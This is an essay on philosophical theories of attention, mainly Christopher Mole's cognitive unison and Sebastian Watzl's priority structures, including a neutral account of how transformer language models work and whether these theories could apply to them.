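# Cognitive unison and priority structures: two theories of attention applied to language models

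## What the dispute is about

Attention is selective: of the many things a person sees, hears, remembers and wants at any moment, a few take up most of that person's mind. Philosophers and psychologists agree on little else about it, and some doubt that the word names a single process. The dispute now matters to computing too, because engineers call a component of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, "attention". Whether these programs attend to anything depends on what attention is, and the philosophers Christopher Mole and Sebastian Watzl have each given an answer definite enough to apply to a language model.

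### What a theory has to cover

People are paying attention when they scan a crowd for a friend to wave to, and when they lie awake in the dark working on an arithmetic problem. When a phone beeps in a cinema, people attend to it even if they would much rather keep watching the film. During a dull lecture, a listener's mind wanders from one idea to the next. According to Watzl's *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, people's attention is on something unrelated to what they are visibly doing almost half of the time.

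These cases have little in common on the surface. The search uses the eyes, unlike the arithmetic. The searcher also chooses to attend, whereas the phone draws attention involuntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* entry gives this variety as the reason a single theory is hard to find.

A theory of attention also has to exclude some kinds of selection. A machine that sorts gumballs by size selects, but it does not attend to them. Retinal cells also select, since they respond only to some wavelengths of light, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science this is not attention. Attention therefore requires something besides selection, and the theories disagree about what that is.

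### Selection for action

One long-standing answer explains attention by the brain's limited capacity. In 1958 the psychologist Donald Broadbent described the brain as a limited communication channel, and those who followed him located attention at the bottleneck where only part of the incoming information gets through. In 1987 the psychologists Odmar Neumann and Alan Allport gave a different reason for selectivity, arguing that a coherent course of action requires it however much the brain can process. On their view, called selection for action, to attend is to select something in order to guide what one does.

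The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Wayne Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action*. Suppose a person with two legs has a football and a basketball in front of them. They have four possible kicks but can make only one at a time, and to kick at all they must pair one ball with one leg. Wu calls this need to link one of many inputs to one of many possible responses the Many-Many Problem. For Wu, attention is the selection of an input to guide a response. More brainpower would not remove the problem, because someone who could work out all four kicks at once would still have to choose one. Thinking raises the same problem. To recall the capital of Germany, a person has to draw on what they know about Germany rather than what they know about France.

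Wu adds that the subject, meaning the whole person or animal, must do the selecting, not merely a neuron or some other part. This requirement excludes the gumball machine, which performs no intentional actions. The theory does not require the subject to be conscious of what they select.

The first claim is that selecting something to guide a response is enough for attending to it. The second is that attending to something requires selecting it in this way.

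Laboratory practice supports the claim that selection is enough for attention. In a classic experiment, people hear a different voice in each ear and repeat aloud what one of them says. Psychologists design the task on the assumption that the listener is attending to the repeated voice. They also credit bees with attention because bees respond selectively to particular locations, although bees have no neocortex, the part of the brain that most research on primate attention examines. Wu argues from such examples in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* that researchers already rely on this principle.

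Counterexamples usually come from habit. Watzl describes someone who comes home and switches on the light in a familiar room. Their hand goes to the switch and not the door handle, so they have selected a target, but their mind may be on something else. The philosopher Cat Saint-Croix makes a similar point about climbing stairs, where a person's feet respond to the exact height of each step and the person almost never notices. In a talk reported by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Carolyn Dicey Jennings went further and described a person who eats ice cream while sleepwalking.

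Wu replies that these people do attend, but automatically. Human eyes jump to a new target one to three times a second, and hardly anyone can say where the last few jumps landed. If people miss that much of their own visual attention, their impression that they were not attending to the light switch is weak evidence that they weren't. Laura Bickel, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, has strengthened the reply with experiments in which a person's past experience with similar things directs their attention without a present intention or a striking stimulus. Past experience might direct attention in the same way during habitual action.

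That seems a fair answer to anyone whose only evidence is introspection. But if a driver attends to the road even when driving absent-mindedly, the difference between careful and absent-minded driving needs a separate explanation. Wu looks for it in how well the driver's selections fit together and serve the driver's intentions.

The claim that attention always involves selection for action is harder to defend. A tune can run through someone's head all afternoon without their doing anything with it. Wu answers that even then the tune must be available to guide a response, and must in fact inform one, though the response is unintended. *A Dilemma for 'Selection‐for‐Action'* (Buehler, 2018) argues that defenders of the theory must either deny clear cases in which something captures attention, or accept them and count many inattentive episodes as attentive. The difficulty is real, because almost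 anything a brain does with a sound could count as a "response" if the word is used loosely enough.

Watzl also objects that selecting has an end point and attending does not, so the two can hardly be the same. Someone interrupted by a phone call while selecting a pair of jeans may not have selected any, but someone interrupted while attending to a song has still attended to it. Wu may have a reply, since on Wu's account a wolf chasing its prey keeps solving the Many-Many Problem for as long as the chase lasts.

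None of this refutes selection for action, and in the later defence Wu argues only that such selection is enough for attention. But that leaves open what attention is when it serves no action, and a theory that doesn't start from action may answer that question better.

### The two rivals

Mole holds that attention, like haste, is a way of doing something rather than a separate process. Philosophers call this view adverbialism about attention. In Mole's version, called cognitive unison, a person performs a task with full attention when no mental resource that could serve the task is busy with something that doesn't serve it (Mole and Henry, *What is Attention?*).

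In *Structures of the Mind*, Watzl holds that attention is the activity of ordering one's current mental states by priority. Someone who attends to a word on a page, for example, puts seeing that word ahead of seeing the other things in view.

Mole's theory is fairly close to selection for action, because it also ties attention to something the person is doing. Watzl's theory does not require the priority ordering to serve any further action.

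### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Given "The ferry left Dover and sailed to", the model assigns a probability to each of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. "Calais" should get a high probability and "because" a very low one.

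Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which changes the numbers a little. Some of the layers are attention layers, which mix information from different positions in the text. In the example, an attention layer can bring information from "ferry" and "Dover" to the position of the final "to", where the model uses it to predict the next token. Other layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

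A forward pass is one run through the whole stack. During a pass, patterns of activity inside the model may carry information, for instance that the journey is by sea. If such a pattern also affects what the model does, it is an internal representation.

A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. A small, ordinary program then picks one token, usually one of the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and a page of writing takes several hundred passes. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout. Only the text and some stored intermediate results change between passes, and the computer could recompute those results from the text.

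A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, stored notes and a goal. The surrounding software gives the model a text that states the goal and describes the tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. When the model writes a request for a tool, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it may also write notes to a file and read them later. An agent that is repairing a program might look at the code, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try again. Each of these steps involves many forward passes.

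### Why the word "attention" settles nothing

In a transformer, "attention" is the name of a piece of arithmetic, so having attention layers does not show that a transformer attends. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position contributes, and blends the contributions in those proportions. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, a comparison of human attention with transformers, call the result "essentially a mathematical construct". The weights for a given position always add up to 1, so the layer does its weighting on any input, including a page of random letters. Engineers also call a computer's storage "memory" without implying that it recalls past experiences.

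An equally quick argument against attention in machines is no better. Zhao and colleagues point out that human attention works under tight capacity limits, while a transformer can process all parts of its input in parallel. This difference would count against attention in machines if the purpose of attention were to cope with scarce capacity, but Watzl thinks it is not. In his view, a mind with the processing power of all of Google's servers would need attention more than humans do, because it would have more to put in order. Zhao and colleagues also state that the transformer architecture has no inherent cognitive states. They may be right, but the arithmetic of the weights cannot show this, just as a description of neurons firing does not by itself show whether anyone is thinking.

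### The questions for each case

Mole and Watzl built their theories around human attention. To apply them to a machine, one has to take their conditions in turn and ask whether the machine meets them. Mole's theory raises these questions:

1. Is there a task? A task is something an agent is doing, under a description that guides how the agent does it. A stone that rolls downhill is doing something, but no description guides it.
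2. Which of the agent's resources could serve the task?
3. Are any of those resources busy with something that does not serve it?

Watzl's theory raises others:

1. Are there subject-level states, meaning states of the whole agent, such as seeing or wanting, as opposed to states of one of its parts?
2. Does an order of priority hold among these states?
3. Does the subject regulate that order, by changing it or keeping it in place?

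The person scanning the crowd is trying to find a friend, and both eyesight and a memory of the friend's face can help. If the searcher is also rehearsing a quarrel with a colleague, and this ties up thinking that could have helped with the search, then by Mole's standard the searcher is not paying full attention to the crowd. For Watzl, the searcher sees faces, wants to find the friend and feels cold. The searcher keeps seeing the faces a higher priority than feeling cold, until the cold gets bad enough to take priority on its own.

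For a language model, the first question on each list matters most, because a "no" rules out attention on that theory. Cognitive unison requires a task that can be done attentively, and the priority structure theory requires subject-level states that a subject can put in order. Experiments can help more with some of the questions than with others. Researchers can give a model two jobs at once and measure whether performance on one suffers, which bears on whether resources are busy elsewhere. No such measurement directly shows that a state belongs to a whole subject. It is also unclear what the subject would be. It could be the model during one forward pass, the model over a whole reply, or the agent together with its tools and notes, and the answers may differ among these.

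## Mole's theory that attention is a manner of performing a task

Mole's questions about tasks and resources rest on adverbialism, the view that attention is a way of doing something. Psychologists have usually looked instead for a process in the mind or brain that takes place whenever someone attends.

### Combustion and haste

Combustion is a process. A chemist explains it by describing what happens when something burns, and wherever that happens there is combustion. Haste cannot be explained this way, because people can do very different things hastily, such as adding up a bill or sewing on a button. Mole and Henry point out that we can know someone was hasty without knowing what they were doing, and know that someone sewed on a button without knowing whether they were hasty. Even a detailed description of sewing is therefore not a theory of haste. Haste is still real, though, and it can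 explain why the button came off a week later.

Mole (2011), in *Attention Is Cognitive Unison*, uses paperweights to show why listing several processes would define attention no better than naming one. Paperweights can be glass, brass or stone. Listing more materials never yields a definition, because plenty of glass, brass and stone objects are not paperweights. An object is a paperweight because of how people use it. Mole thinks psychologists face the same problem when they offer one process for visual attention, another for attentive thought and so on.

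Mole's formal distinction between process and manner is less clear than the examples. He says that we classify events by process when we use the properties that objects have or gain, as when a log turns to ash, and by manner when we use the properties of the events themselves, such as being hurried. Watzl, reviewing *Attention is Cognitive Unison*, argues that this doesn't settle which kind of classification "walking" is. The walker gains a property by changing place, but the movement also has properties of its own, and walking could equally be a type of movement or a manner of moving. Watzl also suspects that the same thing can be a process at one level and a manner at another. For example, a person's attending might be a process in the person that consists in neurons working in a certain manner.

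Mole's theory has predecessors. In 1689 John Locke listed attention among the "modes of thinking", along with reverie and study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these modes to limping and ambling, because someone who has explained walking does not need a separate mechanism to explain limping. In 1886 F. H. Bradley denied that there is any specific act of attention. He thought any activity of body or mind could be attention if interest prompts it and it leaves the person engrossed. Mole agrees that many different activities can be attention, but not that interest must prompt them. For example, a traveller who lies awake on a hot night may keep listening to a fly circling the ceiling without being interested in it.

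Alan White's *Attention* (1964) is the closest predecessor of Mole's theory. White compared attending to practising because neither word specifies the activity. "She is practising" leaves open whether she is at the piano or on the tennis court. White also held that full attention to something consists partly in the absence of activity concerned with other things, and Mole bases the whole theory on that absence.

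### The argument that attention is no process

If attention were a process, it would be present wherever that process occurred. Mole therefore looks for a process that sometimes occurs with attention and sometimes without it.

The main example is feature binding. The psychologist Anne Treisman held that the brain registers colours and shapes separately and attention then joins them, so that a person sees a red tomato and a green apple rather than a green tomato and a red apple. But some people with unilateral neglect, who ignore everything on one side of space, seem to bind features on that side. The meaning of figures shown there affects their later responses, and some visual illusions that require binding still work on them. So binding can occur without attention.

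To take another example, people who have to produce random numbers quickly must keep switching methods or patterns appear in their numbers, so switching is part of doing this task attentively. For someone working out a numerical series, the same switch would be a sign that their attention had lapsed.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention is a cognitive process, then two events that involve the same cognitive processes are either both instances of attention or both not.
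2. Some events that involve feature binding are instances of attention.
3. Some events that involve the same feature binding are not.
4. So attention is not a cognitive process.

Saran (2018), in *Does Mole's Argument That Cognitive Processes Fail to Suffice for Attention Fail?*, makes two objections. One is that Mole's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Saran imagines three events. Two involve the same process, P1, but only one of those two involves attention. The third involves attention and a different process, P2. Saran holds that the premises are all true in this example even though attention is always some cognitive process. This seems to be a mistake. Premise 1 is about every pair of events, including the two with P1, which share a process but differ in attention. Premise 1 is therefore false in the example if attention is a process.

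Saran's other objection is better. C-fibres are nerve cells that fire when a person is in pain, but C-fibres firing in a dish would not be a pain, because they need the rest of a working brain. Saran argues that feature binding is likewise no more than the most noticeable part of what makes up an instance of attention. Premise 1 is plausible if "the same cognitive processes" covers everything that together suffices for attention, but premises 2 and 3 concern only binding. A neglect patient has the same binding as other people, but lacks some of what normally goes with it.

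Levy (2019), in *Is Attending a Mental Process?*, rejects the examples instead. Levy thinks distraction is itself attention, so someone who drifts into a different method while calculating a series is still attending. The pair of cases therefore shows only a change in what the person attends to. This is a fair reply to the number example, but it helps less with neglect, because the patient is not distracted by the things on the ignored side.

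Levy then suggests that attention is a broader process, and that feature binding and the other processes are kinds of it. Mole (2024), in *Attention And Attentiveness*, defends the original argument as valid and rejects this suggestion. If binding were a kind of attention, every case of binding would be a case of attention, just as every oak is a tree, and premise 3 would be false. Mole also rejects the similar proposals that attention is any one of several processes, and that it is related to particular processes as being coloured is related to being red.

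Binding could still be *part* of attention, as an engine is part of a car, and finding an engine outside a car does not show that cars are unreal. In the book, Mole answers that attention is sometimes very simple, and that a theorist who keeps adding parts to get the right verdicts will end up with a trivial theory. This is a good answer to someone who adds pieces of brain processing one at a time. It has less force against Watzl, who agrees that attention is not any particular piece of brain processing and proposes a single process that involves the whole person. The argument therefore does not refute Watzl's theory, and the case for Mole's theory depends largely on how well it explains what it is to perform a task attentively.

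### The definition of cognitive unison

Suppose an agent A is performing a task T. The *background set* of T contains all the cognitive resources that A can, with understanding, bring to bear on T. A's performance of T displays *cognitive unison* if and only if no resource in the background set is occupied with activity that does not serve T. According to Mole, A performs T attentively if and only if the performance displays cognitive unison.

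The agent is normally a whole person or animal. Mole also allows collective agents, and says that a group could attend without being conscious.

A task is an activity guided by the agent's own understanding of it. Looking at a chair is usually a task, because people's understanding of looking guides how they go on looking. Merely seeing the chair usually isn't a task, and neither is tripping over it. A task need not be voluntary. Someone may turn to the window because of a sudden noise, without having decided to, and still be guided by an understanding of looking. Mole requires little understanding, so that infants and animals can have tasks.

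Mole treats understanding as an ability to cope with alternatives. Two people might write out the same correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem, though one has only memorised it and is lost when someone words the question differently. The other can use the same knowledge to work out the distance between two points on a map. Since the proofs match, the difference lies in what else each person could do with the knowledge behind their proof. The range of alternatives someone must handle depends on what Mole calls their "form of life". Watzl finds this too vague to separate what a person does from what merely happens to them, and it certainly leaves borderline cases unclear.

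A resource counts as cognitive only if it uses information in a way that bears directly on the agent's own mental states. For example, a process that operates on a representation of a cup as being within reach must put the agent in a position to see or believe that the cup is within reach, or to wonder whether it is.

The phrase "with understanding" limits the background set to resources that the agent's understanding of the task enables them to use. The better someone understands a task, the more resources they could bring to it, and the more of those resources can stray from it. Mole uses this to explain why people find it hard to keep their minds on things they know well, while a beginner, who has few relevant resources, can fairly easily direct them all to the task. Children, in Mole's view, attend readily but have trouble staying attentive. The people who can do a task competently without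 attention are mostly adults who have mastered it.

The remaining condition is negative. It requires only that resources not be busy with something irrelevant to the task, so an idle resource does not prevent unison. Mole considers requiring instead that some proportion of the resources be working on the task, and admits that the choice between the two versions is not obvious. An agent with few resources can easily meet the negative version, which causes problems when the agent is a simple machine.

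Mole has to amend the definition for people who know more than one way of doing something. Someone who can add on an abacus or in their head might be using the abacus carefully while the abilities needed for mental arithmetic are occupied with something else. Koralus quotes the amended version in *The Erotetic Theory of Attention* (2014). A person performs a larger task attentively if they perform some smaller task that they understand to be a way of performing the larger one, and no resource that could serve the smaller task is occupied with activity that does not serve the larger.

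### A proofreader with a tune in mind

Suppose a proofreader is checking a page of a novel for misspellings. This is a task because the proofreader knows what a misspelling is and reads accordingly, slowly and without much regard for the plot. The background set includes eyesight, knowledge of spelling, and the inner voice for sounding out doubtful words. The proofreading is fully attentive as long as none of these is busy with anything else. The inner voice may be idle for several lines without making the proofreading any less attentive.

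Then a song with lyrics comes into the proofreader's head. The song occupies the inner voice, which could have been sounding out spellings. The proofreader no longer has cognitive unison, and so is no longer paying full attention, even if they still catch every error.

Small changes to the example reverse the verdict. If the page contains the song's lyrics, and singing them silently helps the proofreader notice a missing word, then the inner voice serves the task. A tune without words might use only a musical imagination that could never help with spelling, and so involve nothing in the background set. A proofreader who checks by eye alone, and understands this as a way of proofreading, may count as attentive under the amended definition, provided the inner voice could not have helped with checking by eye.

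Applying the theory requires knowing what a person's resources are and what each could contribute. The number of errors a proofreader catches is not enough to determine this, and the proofreader may not be able to tell either.

### Unison in an orchestra and in the brain

The theory takes its name from music. Players are in unison when they all play the same melody, whatever the melody is. Unison is not located in any one part of the orchestra. A flautist may play the same notes on two evenings and be part of a unison on only one of them, because of what the others are playing. Mole thinks attention is related to brain activity in the same way. If he is right, failing to find a single attention circuit does not show that attention is unreal, although some psychologists have concluded that it does.

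Mole uses the example of a driver who swerves to avoid an unexpected hazard to show how an absence of irrelevant activity can explain something. A particular process detected this hazard, but a different hazard would have required a different process. Keeping the driver's relevant resources free is therefore a better way to help them avoid hazards in general than making sure that any particular detector is active. Unison explains why the driver copes across the whole range of hazards, though not why the person is driving.

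Mole and Henry find the same pattern in biased competition, a theory of attention in the brain that the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan set out in 1995. When several objects are in view, the groups of neurons that respond to them suppress one another. Signals from elsewhere can strengthen one group's response over the others. If a person is looking for something red, for example, the neurons that respond to red things may respond more strongly. When the response to one object becomes dominant in one part of the brain, responses to that object strengthen in other parts, until much of the brain is processing the same object.

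Mole and Henry argue that the attended object is the one whose processing is *dominant*, and that dominance is a manner in which processing occurs. The process that tips the contest explains why one object wins, but they regard it as a cause of attention rather than attention itself.

Critics have complained that biased competition doesn't explain where the signals that tip the competition come from, as if attention itself had to send them. On Mole and Henry's reading, the signals can come from anywhere. Duncan and colleagues give special importance to frontal and parietal brain networks that maintain information about the current task, but they treat these as one strong influence among many, while others in the field treat them as a specialised attention circuit.

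Some leading supporters of biased competition present it as a way to cope with the brain's limited capacity, so Mole's reading is not the only one available. Dominance is also a weaker condition than unison, because an object could dominate a person's processing while some useful resource was being used for something else. In the book, Mole treats competition as one way unison comes about, which seems the safer claim.

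### Attending to two tasks at once

The rule for divided attention follows from the definition. Suppose someone is performing two tasks, each with its own background set. If a resource in both sets is working for only one of the tasks, it is occupied with something that does not serve the other, so the other does not get full attention. The person can therefore give full attention to both tasks only if no shared resource is working for just one of them.

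Mole and Henry hold that two tasks can both have full attention only if their background sets do not overlap, or if the shared resources can serve both tasks equally by doing a single thing. A parent who reads a story aloud while checking it for misprints might be an example, since recognising each word serves both tasks. Mole's book also permits an overlap in which the shared resources are idle. Mole adds that this state is fragile, because if something remarkable happens in one task, it will draw in the shared resources and end the attention to the other.

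In 1972 Alan Allport and colleagues found that people could sight-read piano music while repeating aloud the speech they heard, without doing worse at the repeating. According to Mole, the two tasks draw on separate resources, so each can have full attention. Many other pairs of tasks do interfere with each other. For example, a driver talking on the phone may fail to see a pedestrian straight ahead. Mole has to say that this driver does not fully attend to the road and the conversation at the same time, but switches attention between them.

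Koralus objects that a driver's view of the road does not flicker as attention supposedly comes and goes. Koralus admits that the alternation might be too quick to notice, but then there should be some independent reason to believe in it.

Interference between tasks is also poor evidence that attention is a limited resource. Mole and Henry point out that hasty mental arithmetic might disrupt a hasty visual search, but that would not show that both draw on a limited supply of haste. The tasks may interfere because both use some part of memory or vision that has no special connection with attention.

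### How strict the standard is

People rarely clear their minds of everything irrelevant, so if attention requires unison, full attention is rare. Mole accepts this and regards most of what people ordinarily call attention as partial or divided. Koralus also argues that the theory does not allow for degrees of attention to the same task.

Mole answered this charge in an online *Symposium on Philipp Koralus, “The Erotetic Theory of Attention”*. Suppose an employer lists what a candidate needs to be qualified for a job. Some candidates will be only partially qualified, to different degrees, but this does not show that the list is wrong. The employer needs the list to compare them. Likewise, a definition of attention specifies what partial attention falls short of.

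The book also describes several ways one case of attention may exceed another. The background set may be larger, as it is for standing perfectly still compared with blinking at regular intervals. More of the set may be active, as when someone watches a gripping scene instead of gazing at the view from a train. The resources may be used more intensively, or the person may be harder to distract. Mole sees no need for a single scale, just as it makes sense to ask which of two surgeons is more skilled, but hardly whether a surgeon is more skilled than a golfer.

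The job comparison answers the objection that the theory has no room for degrees, but it leaves the standard just as strict, since a partially qualified candidate is still not qualified. Koralus responded by quoting the book, where Mole says that anything less than unison is not attention at all. Mole could compare attention to flatness. People call a table flat even though it has small bumps, and they might call a reader attentive just as loosely.

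Levy also makes a more specific objection, that activities such as listening and observing already involve attention. A learner driver may spend several minutes just observing the instructor. The learner can observe more or less carefully, but observing at all requires some attention. If attention were a manner that observing could have or lack, it should be possible to observe with no attention, which Levy finds hard to make sense of. Mole suggests that the learner's real task is learning to drive, which a person can do inattentively. But people also watch scenery for its own sake, with no further task. Levy also argues that seeing can't be the underlying activity that is done attentively or inattentively, because seeing is a state and not something a person does.

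Mole can say that looking is a task like any other, and that a careless observer gives it partial attention. This explains why attention in observing comes in degrees, but not why observing, unlike sewing, should guarantee some attention. Perhaps someone counts as observing only if a fair share of the relevant resources is free for it, but this would add to the theory, because the definition includes no minimum share.

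Koralus keeps Mole's idea that attention is a manner of performing a task, but replaces unison with a condition that can be met to different degrees. He calls his account erotetic, from the Greek for questioning, because it links every task to a question whose answer would complete it. For the task of finding a banana, the question is "Where is there a banana?" Koralus treats a question as a pair made up of a domain of candidates, here places, and a function that turns each candidate into a possible answer, here that there is a banana at that place. People attend to a task to the extent that they are sensitive to answers, which means recognising an answer when their senses or thoughts supply one and not mistaking other things for answers.

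On Mole's theory, someone can pay attention to a task without succeeding at it. A knight who searches for the Fountain of Youth will never find it, but the other knights can fairly complain that he isn't paying attention if he wouldn't recognise the fountain on reaching it. Attention can also be divided between tasks. A driver on the phone can be somewhat sensitive to hazards and somewhat sensitive to what the caller is saying at the same time, without switching back and forth.

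This account handles degrees of attention better than unison does, but it is less convincing for activities without an evident goal. In the symposium, Wu objected that people can look at something attentively just to look. Koralus replied that even staring at a wall has a condition of success, since one's gaze can stay on the wall or drift off it. Wu then described someone looking around idly, whose gaze rests on an object for a few seconds before moving on, and who does not care if it drifts. Koralus answered that such a person is moving from one task to another, but this reply begins to let almost any activity count as a task.

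### Distraction and mind-wandering

Mole treats distraction as the opposite of attention, while Watzl and Levy think it is attention to the wrong thing. Watzl describes someone whose attention drifts to a sound at the window. They are not listening attentively, yet much of their attention is on the sound. If both are true, attention can't always consist in doing something attentively.

According to Mole, if a person responds to the sound by starting to listen or look, guided by an understanding of listening or looking, they have taken up a new task and may be performing it attentively. If the sound merely disturbs them, on his view, they have not attended to it. Watzl gives three reasons to reject the second verdict: people ordinarily say that such a noise caught their attention, it stands out in experience much as it would if they had chosen to listen, and what happens in the brain is similar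 in both cases. Taylor (2015) insists in *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention* that a theory of all attention must not leave out clear cases, and a noise that catches someone's attention looks like one.

Mole and Henry suggest that distraction might be related to attention as counterfeit money is to money. A forged banknote works only because it can do some of what real money does, but a theory of money need not count it as money. They admit that the comparison needs much more work.

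Henry's more developed proposal accepts that distracted people attend. Beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is a real belief with a defect. Henry argues that attention similarly aims at giving priority to what matters for the person's goals. Someone whose attention has gone to the noise is really attending, but defectively, and the defect shows in actions such as pressing the wrong key or reaching for a cup with the wrong grip. On this view, attention is still a manner of acting, namely the selectiveness with which people guide what they do.

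This is probably the best reply to Watzl and Levy, but it changes the theory. According to Henry, a distracted typist still attends even though resources that could help with the typing are busy elsewhere. So attention can no longer be defined as unison, which is at most a feature of attention that goes well.

Mind-wandering is harder for Mole's theory to explain. A passenger on a long bus ride thinks of a holiday, then of an old friend, then of what to have for supper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zachary Irving's 2016 account holds that such thinking is attentive but unguided. Mole's theory requires a task, and a task requires guidance by the person's understanding, so if Irving is right, the passenger is attending without performing a task. Henry's proposal does not obviously help, because the passenger has nothing else to do and is not failing at anything.

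Mole could try to describe the daydream as a series of short tasks, such as picturing the beach and then recalling the friend's name. Some daydreams may be like that, but Irving argues that nothing guides the passenger from each thought to the next. In the encyclopedia's entry on attention, Mole acknowledges that theories based on guided tasks need some other account of these cases. Watzl agrees with Mole that people are always doing something when they attend, but wants a notion of doing that is broad enough to include daydreaming.

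## Watzl's theory that attention orders mental states by priority

Watzl's theory can account for the bus passenger whose mind wanders. While the passenger thinks about a holiday, that thought has priority over seeing the road and hearing the engine. When the thought of an old friend comes up, the order changes. The passenger doesn't have to be trying to do anything. According to Watzl, attending is the activity of regulating such an order, by moving mental states up or down in it or keeping them in place.

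In *Structures of the Mind*, Watzl compares the mind to a newspaper. Thoughts, perceptions and feelings are the stories, each about some part of the world or oneself. Attention is the newspaper that contains these stories rather than another story, with one on the front page and others in small print further back. An editor can move a story to the front page without changing its text.

Watzl distinguishes this ordering from filtering, because a filter discards what it does not let through, whereas low-priority states remain part of the order. A state can only have priority relative to other states. The order also includes feelings. If two people look at the same guest, one with love and the other with spite, Watzl holds that they attend differently because different emotions have priority.

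### Why attention needs other mental states

To attend to a siren, a person has to hear it, think about it, imagine it or worry about it. Watzl concludes that attending to something always depends on being in some other mental state about it.

Attending to something is different from seeing or hearing it, because attention can shift while what a person sees stays the same. A reader can decide to attend to the colour of the window instead of the words on the page, and do so at once, but has no such direct control over what there is to see.

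In *Is attention a non-propositional attitude?*, Watzl looks for an explanation of both facts. The philosopher Adam Pautz has suggested that attending to something is just thinking about it, but an explosion can capture someone's attention before they have thought anything about it. Watzl uses the example of a thought about coffee to argue against another view, that attending is a way of perceiving or thinking.

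Suppose one person wonders who would like coffee, and it occurs to them that Ed wants coffee. Another person wonders whether Ed wants coffee or tea, and also concludes that Ed wants coffee. Their thoughts are true in the same circumstances, but the first person's attention is on Ed and the second's is on the coffee. If they said the thought aloud, they would stress different words. Watzl infers that attention can pick out part of a thought, and so cannot just be a way of having the whole thought.

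Watzl's own explanation is that the other mental states are *parts* of attention. Nobody can play tennis without moving a racket, because moving a racket is part of playing tennis. Likewise, seeing the window is part of attending to it visually. The other part is that this seeing has priority over other states. The parts of a single thought can also be ordered by priority. In the first person's thought, the part that refers to Ed has priority over the part that attributes wanting coffee to him. These parts cannot occur separately, since nobody can refer to Ed in thought without thinking something about him.

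The coffee example is a good argument against treating attention as a way of thinking or seeing, but it is less effective against Mole, who treats attention as a way of performing a task. Finding out who wants coffee and finding out what Ed wants are different tasks, so Mole can say that the two people are attending to different things.

Watzl also denies that attending to something is representing it as important. People can believe that their keys are very important and still leave the house without them. A belief about importance can also be false, but it makes little sense to describe attention as true or false, even when it is wasted on something like a neighbour's loud music.

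The theory gives a simple account of attention to things that do not exist. A patient with tinnitus complains that a ringing sound makes it impossible to concentrate. The doctor can truthfully say that there is no sound, but not that the patient's attention only seems to be on something. If attention were a relation between a person and an object, it would be hard to say what the object was. On Watzl's theory, the patient's auditory experience takes priority over thinking about work, which is enough to engage the patient's attention whether or not there is a sound.

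### The priority relation

The basic relation is *weak priority*. It holds between two current mental states, *a* and *b*, when *a* has at least as much priority as *b*, written *a* ≥ *b*. Economists treat preference in the same way when they start from "at least as good as". Watzl uses weak priority to define two further relations:

- *Strict priority*: *a* > *b* if *a* ≥ *b* and not *b* ≥ *a*.
- *Equal priority*: *a* ~ *b* if *a* ≥ *b* and *b* ≥ *a*.

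Weak priority cannot be defined in terms of strict priority. If neither of two states has strict priority over the other, they may be equal, or there may be no priority relation between them. Watzl (2014), in *Attentional Organization and the Unity of Consciousness*, had started from a strict relation, in which one experience is peripheral to another. Weak priority adds a way to distinguish experiences that are level with each other from experiences that are not ranked relative to each other, which the strict relation alone cannot do.

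A state is at the top if no other state has strict priority over it. A *priority system* is a set of states in which priority relations connect each state to every other, directly or through other states.

Take a student at a kitchen table who is in five mental states:

- L: seeing the words of a letter from the landlord
- W: worrying about the rent
- M: hearing music on the radio
- H: feeling hungry
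- C: seeing the yellow curtains

The same five states can stand in many different orders:

| What the student is doing | Priority relations |
|---|---|
| Reading the letter closely | L > W > M ~ H > C |
| Listening to the music | M > L ~ W > H > C |
| Following the letter and the music together | L > W and M > W, with W > H > C |
| Taking everything in equally | L ~ W ~ M ~ H ~ C |
| Attending in two unconnected systems | L > W > C, and separately M > H |

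When the student turns from the letter to the music, the radio is no louder, the letter is still in view, and the hunger and worry are as strong as before. The student has the same mental states before and after, and the shift in attention is a change in their order of priority. In practice, turning to the music might also make it sound slightly louder, but Watzl regards this as an effect of attention rather than part of what attention is.

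Watzl calls an order "spiky" when one state has priority over all the others, as in intense concentration on a single object. In a flat order, all the states have equal priority. Watzl's example is someone on holiday who takes in all of their surroundings at once. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares such attention to a lantern rather than a spotlight, and thinks babies attend this way much more than adults do.

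Watzl treats comparisons between mental states as basic. He rejects the natural assumption that each state has its own amount of attention and that the order follows from these amounts, as people's heights determine who is taller. One of his arguments is that people can stack books in the order they want to read them without first giving each book a mark. This is not very convincing, since marking ten books takes ten judgements, while sorting them by comparing two at a time can take more than twenty. His other argument comes from biased competition, a theory in which groups of neurons suppress one another and attention depends on how strongly a group responds relative to the groups it competes with. This is better evidence, but it concerns human brains, and attention could work differently in other systems.

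In a review of Watzl's 2017 book *Structuring Mind*, Silins discusses an odd consequence of treating attention as purely comparative. On Watzl's theory, if someone gradually nods off while watching a film, their level of attention to it does not fall as long as nothing else overtakes the film in the priority order. Watzl accepts that the theory allows this and suggests other ways of describing such cases. Silins thinks that the viewer's attention plainly does fall, and that people know this from experience rather than theory. Watzl could perhaps reply that a drowsy viewer does less to maintain the order, since attending is the activity of regulating the order and not just the order itself.

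Watzl also allows priority to be circular. A person might put work before friends, friends before exercise, and exercise before work. No set of amounts could produce this pattern, so if it occurs, priority cannot always depend on amounts. But the example uses "priority" in its everyday sense, as Silins points out, and Watzl's sense is different. It also concerns a person's long-term commitments, whereas the theory is about current mental states. It is hard to imagine what it would be like for three current states to form such a circle, with none at the top.

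### Can priority remain undefined?

Watzl does not define priority in other terms, and he expects any such definition to be circular or open to counterexamples. He considers attention a basic feature of the mind, as knowledge and perception probably are, and people can understand knowledge without a definition of it.

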